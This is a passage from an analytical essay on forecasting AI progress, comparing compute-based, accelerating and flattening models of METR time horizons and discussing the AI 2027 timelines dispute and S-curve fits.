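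It roughly did. The data set has 30 points and covers about four orders of magnitude. Most of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, though the researchers also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the ratio of data to model size differed between models. After a correction like Owen's, the share explained rose to 94.9%.

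The slope is about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8, or one and a half doublings. This is better evidence that compute lengthens time horizons than any fit across the whole history of AI, because training methods hardly vary within a family. But it comes from only two families, and the trend still bent somewhat at the top. A curve whose slope declines as compute grows fitted slightly better, at 97.2%.

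### How long the delays would be

To turn the relation into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that growth would then continue at its rate from 2029 to 2030. On this path, compute would grow at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

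Demanding milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress toward them has to happen after 2028, when growth is slow. Delays are also longer if the slope declines. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability then comes seven years late instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues projected their dates from the pace of 2019 to 2025, which proved too slow within months. At the faster pace that Kwa and colleagues also considered, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or earlier, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. The slowdown would therefore delay only later milestones. The proportional relation doesn't depend on the starting pace, so it is more useful to forecasters than the published dates.

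The argument's weakest assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to software progress. Whitfill and colleagues tested what happens if human researchers also contribute. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

That check doesn't cover AI systems that do research themselves, since their labour supply could grow much faster than any company's staff. The model assumes that these systems could not speed up software progress without more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues instead that there is a good chance a lack of compute would not hold back such a speed-up.

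### How fast software improves

Researchers can't observe software progress directly, so they estimate how much capability extra compute should have added and attribute the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. Any error in the compute estimate therefore carries over to the estimate of software progress.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate software progress by subtracting growth in training compute from growth in effective compute, both on a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm rises by about 1.2 a year. Dividing by 0.45, the slope of log time horizon against log effective compute, gives the required growth in effective compute, about 2.7 on the same scale, or 15-fold a year. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, it accounts for 1.4 of the 2.7. The remaining 1.3 corresponds to their central estimate of software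 progress, about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Ho and colleagues used the same logic with their own capability scale and three generations of Llama models. They measured how much capability rose with compute within each generation, then used that slope to remove the effect of compute from the whole record.

| Model family used for the slope | Capability gain per unit of log compute | Implied software progress a year | 95% interval |
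|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

Extra compute seems to have helped LLaMA 3.1 less than the older families. If compute contributed less, software must have contributed more to the same overall progress, so the estimate rises to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low slope and distrust it, but had no firm reason to exclude it. The sixfold figure comes from the average slope of the three families. Adding Qwen 2.5 and other models trained partly on the output of larger ones lowered it to about fivefold. Another calculation that followed the models with the best software instead of the most capable models gave ninefold.

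These estimates also assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. A new method might save little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

The uncertainty matters less if software progress slows in proportion to compute growth. In the illustration, the ECI rises by 15 points a year with fivefold compute growth. The table repeats this illustration for different rates of software progress.

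| Software progress a year | ECI points per tenfold step | Yearly gain if compute slows to 2× and software does not slow | Yearly gain if both slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3.5× | 12 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 6× | 10 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 50× | 6 | 12.5 | 6.5 |

If compute and software progress slow by the same proportion, total progress slows by that proportion too, regardless of how much each contributed. If only compute slows, the forecast varies by a factor of nearly two, depending on their shares. For a forecaster who expects a compute slowdown, it is therefore more useful to learn how strongly software progress depends on compute than to estimate its past speed more precisely.

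### Forecasting the supply of compute

A fit against compute helps forecasters only if they can predict compute better than they can predict capability. The record up to 2023 was encouraging. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Epoch AI extended that figure at fourfold and fivefold growth a year and got 1 to 3 × 10^25 for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. That range includes its estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25.

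This check was made afterwards, using growth rates taken partly from the same period. Growth rates measured only on models before GPT-3 ranged from about threefold to sevenfold a year, and would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute for GPT-4. At 10 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that range corresponds to a difference of about 9 points.

The case for a slowdown in compute growth is that larger projects take longer to get from planning to use. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, sets out these waits. A company can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but it needs about half a year to buy chips on a larger scale, one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre, and four to five years if its plans require a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in compute adds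 about a year. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer waits mean slower growth. At its growth rate at the time, about 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The slowdown need not reach training immediately. Epoch AI thought that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving training a larger share of their chips. Developers have also lengthened their training runs by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* predicts that this lengthening will end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months are uneconomical. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold. In the illustration,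 that lowers the ECI gain from 15 to 13.5 points a year if software progress keeps its pace, and to about 12 if it does not.

Spending on compute had not slowed by November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts its growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it is only indirect evidence about training. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can expand their compute faster than chip production grows for some years, but not indefinitely.

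Compute forecasts for later years span a very wide range. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that if chip production were the only limit, a training run could use 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 operations by 2030. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, a difference of about 17 ECI points. Forecasting compute separately therefore makes the assumptions visible but doesn't remove much of the uncertainty about 2030.

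### Undisclosed and incomplete compute figures

The most practical objection is that the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish training compute figures. Pimpale and colleagues had the same problem in early 2025, when they moved from testing methods to forecasting scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Too few frontier models had public compute figures, so the team used its two-step method, which predicts Elo ratings from release dates and then benchmark scores from Elo ratings.

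Scores on such benchmarks depend heavily on the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. With a simple set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the best public set-up reached 62%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple and highly tuned set-ups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that the model starts from, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

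| Benchmark | Simple set-up, January 2026 forecast | Tuned set-up, January 2026 forecast | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for tuned set-ups was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level about a year early, although Epoch AI notes that its score covers only five of the seven tasks. The survey's forecasts were more accurate on RE-Bench and about equally accurate on the other two benchmarks.

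These results provide little evidence about compute, which was not an input, but they do show how a change in training methods can make a forecast less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the reasoning era, and warned that reasoning models might progress faster. A forecast based on pre-training compute would have needed the same warning.

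Forecasters can partly get around the secrecy by estimating compute from hardware. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, systems of about 100,000 newer chips in 2024, and the 400,000 to 500,000 still newer chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Total computing power rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The Abilene site would be enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^27 operations. But hardware estimates show how much compute a developer could use, which may be much more than it does use.

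GPT-5 is the standard example. Each earlier GPT model used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used about a fifteenth of that, probably less than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. The trend in the largest training runs had still continued, since fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 leads almost exactly to the estimate for Grok 4, but the largest run no longer produced the best model.

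Defenders of the method can reply that effective compute still rose. GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, which accounts for 5 ECI points at 10 points per tenfold increase. For software to account for the other 19 points between the two models, its efficiency would have had to improve about sixfold a year over 29 months, which matches Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Across Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's compute, the required improvement is between fourfold and tenfold a year.

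GPT-4.5 weakens this reply. According to tmychow, it used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and performed at least as well as the Llama 3 trend predicted, so extra compute still helped. But on Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning, the frontier rose by only about 12 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The tenfold increase in compute would account for 10 of those points, leaving 2 for almost two years of software progress. Software progress of sixfold a year should have added about 15. Much of the software gain apparently came with reasoning training and was limited to models that had it. A constant yearly rate averages over that jump, and a forecaster in 2023 could not have predicted the jump from compute.

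Some apparent software progress may also come from compute that the usual figures omit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Many data sets, like the figures that Pimpale and colleagues used, leave out the compute for both post-training and answering questions, although the same model can score higher when it works on a question for longer.

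Experiments are also missing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that they used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, with final training runs and service to customers using the rest. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so total research compute probably grew while the final run shrank.

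Whitfill and colleagues avoid some of these gaps by counting all research compute, including experiments but not the compute used to answer users. They estimated it from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data on OpenAI's spending, and had to guess which chips the company used, what they cost and how fully it used them. This wider measure is better for forecasting the frontier because a developer can move compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments without changing the total.

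No measure of compute will reflect an improvement in methods that needs no extra compute. METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, so even a forecaster who knew Anthropic's compute exactly would have missed the acceleration.

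## The case for an accelerating curve

Extending a straight line assumes that each doubling of the time horizon will be about as hard as the last. Forecasters who expect acceleration think that later doublings will be easier, that AI systems will help developers reach them sooner, or both.

The most detailed version of this case comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines both effects with a possible slowdown in compute and hiring, so its forecasts can show progress speeding up or slowing down.

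### Tasks of unlimited length

Kwa and colleagues, who fitted METR's straight line, also explained why it might not continue forever. Suppose an AI system succeeds at least half the time on every task that human experts can complete, however long. Its 50% time horizon then has no upper limit, because no task is long enough to push its success rate below 50%. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if developers ever build such a system, the horizon must outgrow any exponential by then.

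Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a more intuitive version of this argument in the comments on METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. He imagined a system that reliably finishes projects that take a professional ten years. If its horizon doubled every six months, it would need two more years of progress to finish 160-year projects. Kokotajlo doubted that the ten-year system would lack any skill the longer projects required.

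But people also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI system could match them and still have a finite 50% horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's records to estimate that the professionals METR paid would complete 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of month-long ones. METR gives these figures little weight because its pay scheme did not encourage people to finish long tasks. Human task times are still hard to interpret for very ambitious projects. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but few other mathematicians could have done it in that time.

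The post proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than people. Suppose the log-odds of success on a task of length t are a − b log t, with separate values of a and b for the model (M) and for people (H). The two success curves cross where

log t = (a_M − a_H) / (b_M − b_H).

If a_M is larger than a_H, this length grows without limit as b_M falls towards b_H, and it becomes infinite once the model loses reliability with task length as slowly as people do. By contrast, the model's 50% horizon is the length t at which log t = a_M / b_M. That horizon becomes infinite only if b_M falls to zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder for the model than shorter ones.

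This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Claude Opus 4.5 had already roughly matched the human slope in November 2025. Matching that slope implies an unbounded horizon, but it doesn't show that the model can do any project a person can, because METR's human results fall off very quickly with task length.

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that a system far better than people would probably have an unbounded horizon even at a fixed 80% success rate. His definition gives the system as much time as a typical human colleague would take, and a corresponding share of compute, so it has more room to correct mistakes on longer tasks. He compares the system to human programmers working 100 times faster. If a programmer succeeds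 on 2% of attempts, but can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%.

This calculation depends on failures being recoverable. Suppose instead that every hour of work has the same small chance, ε, of a mistake that ruins the project. The chance of success after t hours is then (1 − ε)^t, and the 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε hours. An error rate of 1% an hour gives a horizon of 69 hours, and an error rate of 0.1% gives 690. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but no error rate above zero makes it infinite. If developers halved the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon would grow exponentially for as long as they kept doing so.

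The argument for an unbounded horizon is therefore stronger if AI systems fail on long tasks because the tasks are difficult than if they fail because long tasks offer more chances for an irreversible mistake. METR's longer tasks are harder and also have more steps, so its results do not separate the two explanations.

### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

Lifland also argues that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. A one-minute task may depend on knowing a particular command, while a project lasting months depends more on planning, dividing up the work, noticing mistakes and revising the plan. People use these skills repeatedly, on the project as a whole and on each part.

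Specialised knowledge helps with a narrower range of tasks. Lifland therefore expects the step from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks to take less additional effective compute than the step from one-minute to two-minute tasks. Similarly, a system that has learned to manage a week-long project should already have much of what it needs for a month-long one.

But an AI system still has to learn these skills. A commenter on METR's post objected that examples of more advanced work are much scarcer, and that longer tasks give a model more material to process. Both would make training harder as tasks got longer. Another participant, replying to a different objection, conceded that the argument from definitions had become less convincing but said the comparison of skills had become more interesting. That comparison bears on how difficult each doubling might be, whereas the unbounded-horizon argument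 concerns only the end of the curve.

Neither argument necessarily applies to the ECI. Lifland's best guess is that the ECI will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute even if the time horizon accelerates, because only the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. He thinks the ECI could still accelerate over time if AI systems made effective compute grow faster.

### AI systems that speed up research

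AI systems can make effective compute grow faster by helping researchers find better algorithms. In the model from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI systems do a fraction f of the work almost instantly, so people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work doubles effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

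Research output rises by much less, because researchers also need compute for experiments. In the model, output is proportional to

(L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ,

where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. The author's ranges put α roughly between 0.1 and 0.35. With α = 0.2 and the same compute, automating half the work raises output by 15%, automating 90% raises it by 58%, and automating 99% raises it 2.5-fold.

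Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation for software progress, β measures this difficulty and λ measures how much extra inputs help. The input considered here is research effort instead of experimental compute. Suppose AI systems do all the research and their combined effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7% when λ is 0.6 and lowers it by about 7% when λ is 0.4.

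Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* expresses this condition with a parameter r, which corresponds to λ/β here. Once AI systems take over AI research, progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Otherwise, automation gives research an initial boost, after which the growth rate falls, or stays constant if r is exactly 1. Forethought also expects r to decline as software approaches its physical limits, so any acceleration would eventually end.

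One reader of METR's post suspected double counting, since AI assistance had already contributed to the past trend. The reply was that AI assistance still affected overall progress by only a few per cent, too little to show in the data, but that the effect could become large. That answers the objection for early 2025, but forecasters have to revise the baseline as researchers use AI more.

Rapid automation does not require an accelerating curve. METR's simple model leaves out both superexponential growth in the time horizon and full automation of research, yet its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. In its sample runs, software efficiency grows very fast but more slowly than an exponential. The parameters are mostly educated guesses, so the exact date is less informative than the model's prediction of rapid automation without assuming acceleration.

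### How d sets the shape

The AI Futures Project represents the difficulty of longer tasks with a single number, d, called the doubling difficulty growth factor. If the next doubling of the time horizon requires effective compute to grow by τ orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the second requires dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. Growth is superexponential if d is below 1, exponential if d equals 1, and slower than exponential if d is above 1.

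If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, d also gives the ratio between successive doubling times. With a first doubling time of T, n doublings take

T + dT + d²T + … + d^(n−1)T = T(1 − d^n)/(1 − d).

If d is below 1, d^n shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the total never exceeds T/(1 − d). If the first doubling takes four months and d = 0.9, the next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and all the doublings together, including the first, take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If d = 1, every doubling takes four months and the horizon is finite at every date.

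The table starts from a one-hour horizon and shows how many months it takes to reach longer ones, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doublings | Time horizon | d = 1 | d = 0.92 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 hours | 20 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | about 6 working months | 40 | 28 | 26 | 21 |
| 20 | about 500 working years | 80 | 41 | 35 | 26 |
| No limit | infinite | never | 50 | 40 | 27 |

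The curves differ by only a few months over the first five doublings, even though their longer-term forecasts are completely different. Ordinary measurement error could easily lead a forecaster to mistake one curve for another. Small errors in d also matter more as d approaches 1. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the time to an infinite horizon from 40 to 80 months, and raising d to 0.99 increases that time to 400 months, more than 33 years.

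In the AI Futures Project's model, changing d alone shifts the predicted arrival of superintelligence by years. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

| Other settings | d below 1 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | July 2034 (d = 0.92) | after 2045 |
| "2027" settings | December 2027 (d = 0.85) | November 2034 |

These dates also depend on the growth of compute and on AI's contribution to research, so they do not follow from the geometric series alone. A higher d pushes milestones into later years, when the project expects compute to grow more slowly, and that slower growth delays them further. The "2027" settings still produce superintelligence by 2034 without superexponential growth in the time horizon, because the other assumptions are aggressive too.

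In a January 2026 note, one of METR's time-horizon researchers agreed that the argument for an eventually infinite horizon was good, but objected that little data showed how superexponential its growth would be. The researcher calculated that changing the parameter d alone could move the arrival of the first automated coder, an AI system able to replace a company's entire coding staff, from 2028 to 2050. With another set of the project's parameters, d = 1 gives 2035. A forecaster who is unsure about d therefore can't give a precise date, even with a careful model of everything else.

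The project's own value for d comes largely from judgement. Lifland estimated how much harder various steps would be, without first checking what his answers implied for d. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave about 0.93, while comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave about 0.7. His estimates therefore imply a curve that bends slowly at first and more sharply later, which a constant d can't reproduce.

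He kept the constant for simplicity and chose a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past results poorly. He acknowledges that his estimates are weak evidence, but says there is little other evidence available.

### The dispute over AI 2027

The same assumption had already caused an argument in 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that could do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025, assuming the first doubling would take 4.5 months.

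Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last (superexponential growth), a 45% chance that growth would be steady, and a 10% chance that doublings would take longer and longer. Nikola Jurkovic gave these 40%, 50% and 10%. In support of acceleration, they cited METR's faster trend since 2024 and their impression that people find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. They added that AI might not share this pattern, since it had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

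The two forecasters also disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. The dates below follow from their central figures, before adjusting for faster research or the time needed to make the system cheap and fast enough.

| Required 80% horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

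Acceleration brings Jurkovic's milestone forward by 16 months and Lifland's by three years. It also makes the choice of milestone much less important, because the accelerating curve reaches infinity in December 2028. The two milestones are eight months apart on that curve, compared with more than two years with steady doublings.

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, objecting mainly that Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed the shape of the curve without strong theoretical or empirical support, when many different curves fitted METR's data. The recent increase in pace might be temporary or a change to a faster exponential.

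Titotal also found that the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon. The formula T/(1 − d) contains only the first doubling time and d, so starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes gives the same date. The AI Futures Project replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings are slower at shorter horizons under superexponential growth.

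By that rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be about 36 doublings behind one with a 15-minute horizon, and its next doubling would take about 16 years, compared with 4.5 months for the 15-minute system. The curve is therefore consistent, but this is not independent evidence for it.

Another criticism was that the model reproduced the past badly when titotal ran it backwards. The project attributed this mostly to a coding error that had exaggerated the effect of AI on research. After the correction, the superexponential curve matched past results much better, although Lifland called this lucky because he and Jurkovic had not tested it before publication.

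Correcting that error made the median forecast nine months later. The correction and other changes together moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The project conceded that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence of superexponential growth. It based its case instead on the arguments about unlimited task lengths and transferable skills, and said it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Titotal was therefore right that the curve's form came from argument, not measurement. The project defends its approach by arguing that people must make plans that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and that an explicit model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

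That defence justifies publishing such a model, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the model's dates. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 study, broadly agreed with the argument for acceleration. But he explained in the comments on METR's post that the team had considered a superexponential forecast too speculative for an academic paper. The data were not enough to determine whether each doubling should take 10% or 20% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the forecast horizon becomes infinite after 40 months at 10%, but after 20 months at 20%.

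### When the bend would begin

A time horizon that eventually becomes infinite could get there by almost any path. For example, it could double every four months for another ten years and turn sharply upwards only as AI systems approached human reliability on every task. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable but thinks a gradual bend is more likely.

Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin when horizons reach weeks to months, because projects of that length depend much more on planning and error correction. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it can't test this prediction directly. A straight line through today's measurements is consistent with Lifland's view, and a slight upward bend would support it only weakly.

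Growth may start to accelerate earlier on some tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that growth is already superexponential on software projects that need few new ideas and have results that are easy and cheap to check. It estimates that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such projects, perhaps 20 times as long as on METR's suite.

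A model can write its own tests, run them and keep correcting its work, so most mistakes do not ruin the project. In two large software projects, the author's system completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. On a machine-learning research task with little room for easy improvements, it made a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress, mainly because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas.

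These results support the claim that error correction can lengthen horizons very quickly. They are much weaker evidence for a particular curve, because they come from a few projects and one researcher's estimates of how long people would have taken, not from a series of dated measurements. The author also thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter, and expected it to still be only hours or days at the end of 2026.

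## The case for a curve that flattens

Forecasters who expect AI progress to flatten mostly accept that models have improved quickly since 2024. They attribute the improvement to reasoning training and expect this method to reach its limits, as they think earlier methods did. Some infer those limits from the shape of METR's data, and others from the cost of the training and of the longer answers it produces.

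### An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the statistical case. They took 15 record-setting models from METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons themselves:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. Kwa and colleagues had rejected such a curve because their data did not show where it might level off. Ge and colleagues included METR's later models and got a definite answer. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025, before the release of the last three models.

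A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its height at the inflection point is half its ceiling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a little over three months before the inflection point, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and GPT-5, released two months after it, had a horizon of 137 minutes. A curve that passes near both reaches about 110 minutes at the inflection point, so it must level off at about 220 minutes.

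Ge and colleagues still consider continued exponential growth plausible. They aimed to show that a plateau fits the same data and that forecasts of exponential growth are therefore fragile.

### Progress as a product of S-curves

A fitted curve gives no reason why progress should level off, so Ge and colleagues also propose a cause. They treat the base model and reasoning as two technologies whose effects multiply:

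h = γ₁ b(d) (1 + γ₂ r(d)).

Base ability, b, and reasoning ability, r, follow separate logistic curves, and r is zero for models without reasoning. In the fitted model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and reasoning ability reaches its own on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until they became too expensive, then reasoning took over, and it will level off too.

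A series of such technologies can look like one long exponential. Suppose each new technology multiplies the time horizon by 32 over two years and then adds nothing more. If a new one arrives every two years, the whole record lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. When no new technology arrives, the line goes flat. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that breakthroughs will continue at their past rate. Ge and colleagues agree that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but see no guarantee that they will continue.

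The paper also includes a theorem about k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points, multiplied together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) σ(x − 2α) … σ(x − kα).

Each curve grows like e^x well before its inflection point and is almost constant well after it. The product f of k curves therefore grows like e^(kx) at first, like e^((k−1)x) once one curve has levelled off, and so on. With three curves, the slope of the logarithm of f falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. A few noisy measurements from the early part could look like a steady exponential even though growth was already slowing.

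METR's trend has accelerated rather than flattened, with doubling times falling from about seven months to about four. The fitted model can account for this if reasoning has a stronger effect than the technology before it, but the theorem cannot, because it assumes that all the curves are alike. The theorem shows that a product of S-curves must level off, but not that METR's trend has been such a product.

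### What the errors measure

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error on the 15 models. METR records horizons in minutes, so the square root of this error is a typical error in minutes. The two-part curves all use the formula with base ability (b) and reasoning (r), but differ in the shapes of b and r. A spline is a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
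|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part, logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part, spline | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part, exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The table measures error in minutes, so the logistic curves' apparent easy win depends almost entirely on the newest models. If a curve gives GPT-2 four seconds instead of two, it is wrong by a factor of two, yet the squared error is only about 0.001. If it is 10% too low for GPT-5's 137 minutes, the squared error is about 188, or 170,000 times as large. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where equal ratios count equally. The single logistic curve is fitted to minimise the same error that the table reports, which gives it an advantage. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

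The two-part exponential has the worst score in the table, but this is weak evidence against exponential growth. The curve includes METR's as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero, so it could have matched METR's error. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part curves to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons.

The single logistic curve in effect describes only the models since late 2024. A rough reconstruction, with a ceiling of 220 minutes and a slope that matches o1's 39 minutes, gives 138 minutes for GPT-5, which is almost exactly right. But it gives GPT-4 about 14 seconds instead of 4 minutes, and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second instead of two seconds.

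There are also too few data points to determine a ceiling. The two-part model's trend has six parameters, compared with two for METR's line, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same models they used to fit it. At most seven of those models use reasoning, and all of them came out more than six months before the predicted inflection point for reasoning.

METR avoids logistic fits because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Doubling a logistic curve's ceiling and moving its inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve nearly unchanged.

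### What later models showed

AI models have improved faster than both the two-part model and METR's exponential predicted. The two forecasts are similar until about 3 July 2026, so if either had been right, measurements before then could hardly have shown which.

New measurements contradicted the single logistic curve almost at once. METR added GPT-5.2 to its results on 4 February 2026, the week the paper appeared, and Lee's figures imply that its horizon was about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed later that month with about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its wide interval, five hours, is above the curve's ceiling.

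The two-part model allows more growth. METR's old seven-month trend reaches about five hours in June 2026, so the two-part forecast for that month must be similar. Reasoning would then be halfway to its own ceiling. The horizon could at most roughly double, to about ten hours, unless base ability still had much room to rise. METR's result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, was at least 16 hours, which *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* calls the upper edge of the benchmark's range. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so the result is better evidence that the horizon had passed ten hours than of its exact length.

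METR published its next round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months. The exact horizon is uncertain because METR estimated how long people would need for the new, longer tasks. But a working week is about ten times the ceiling of the single logistic curve, and the usual measurement errors are far too small to explain that gap.

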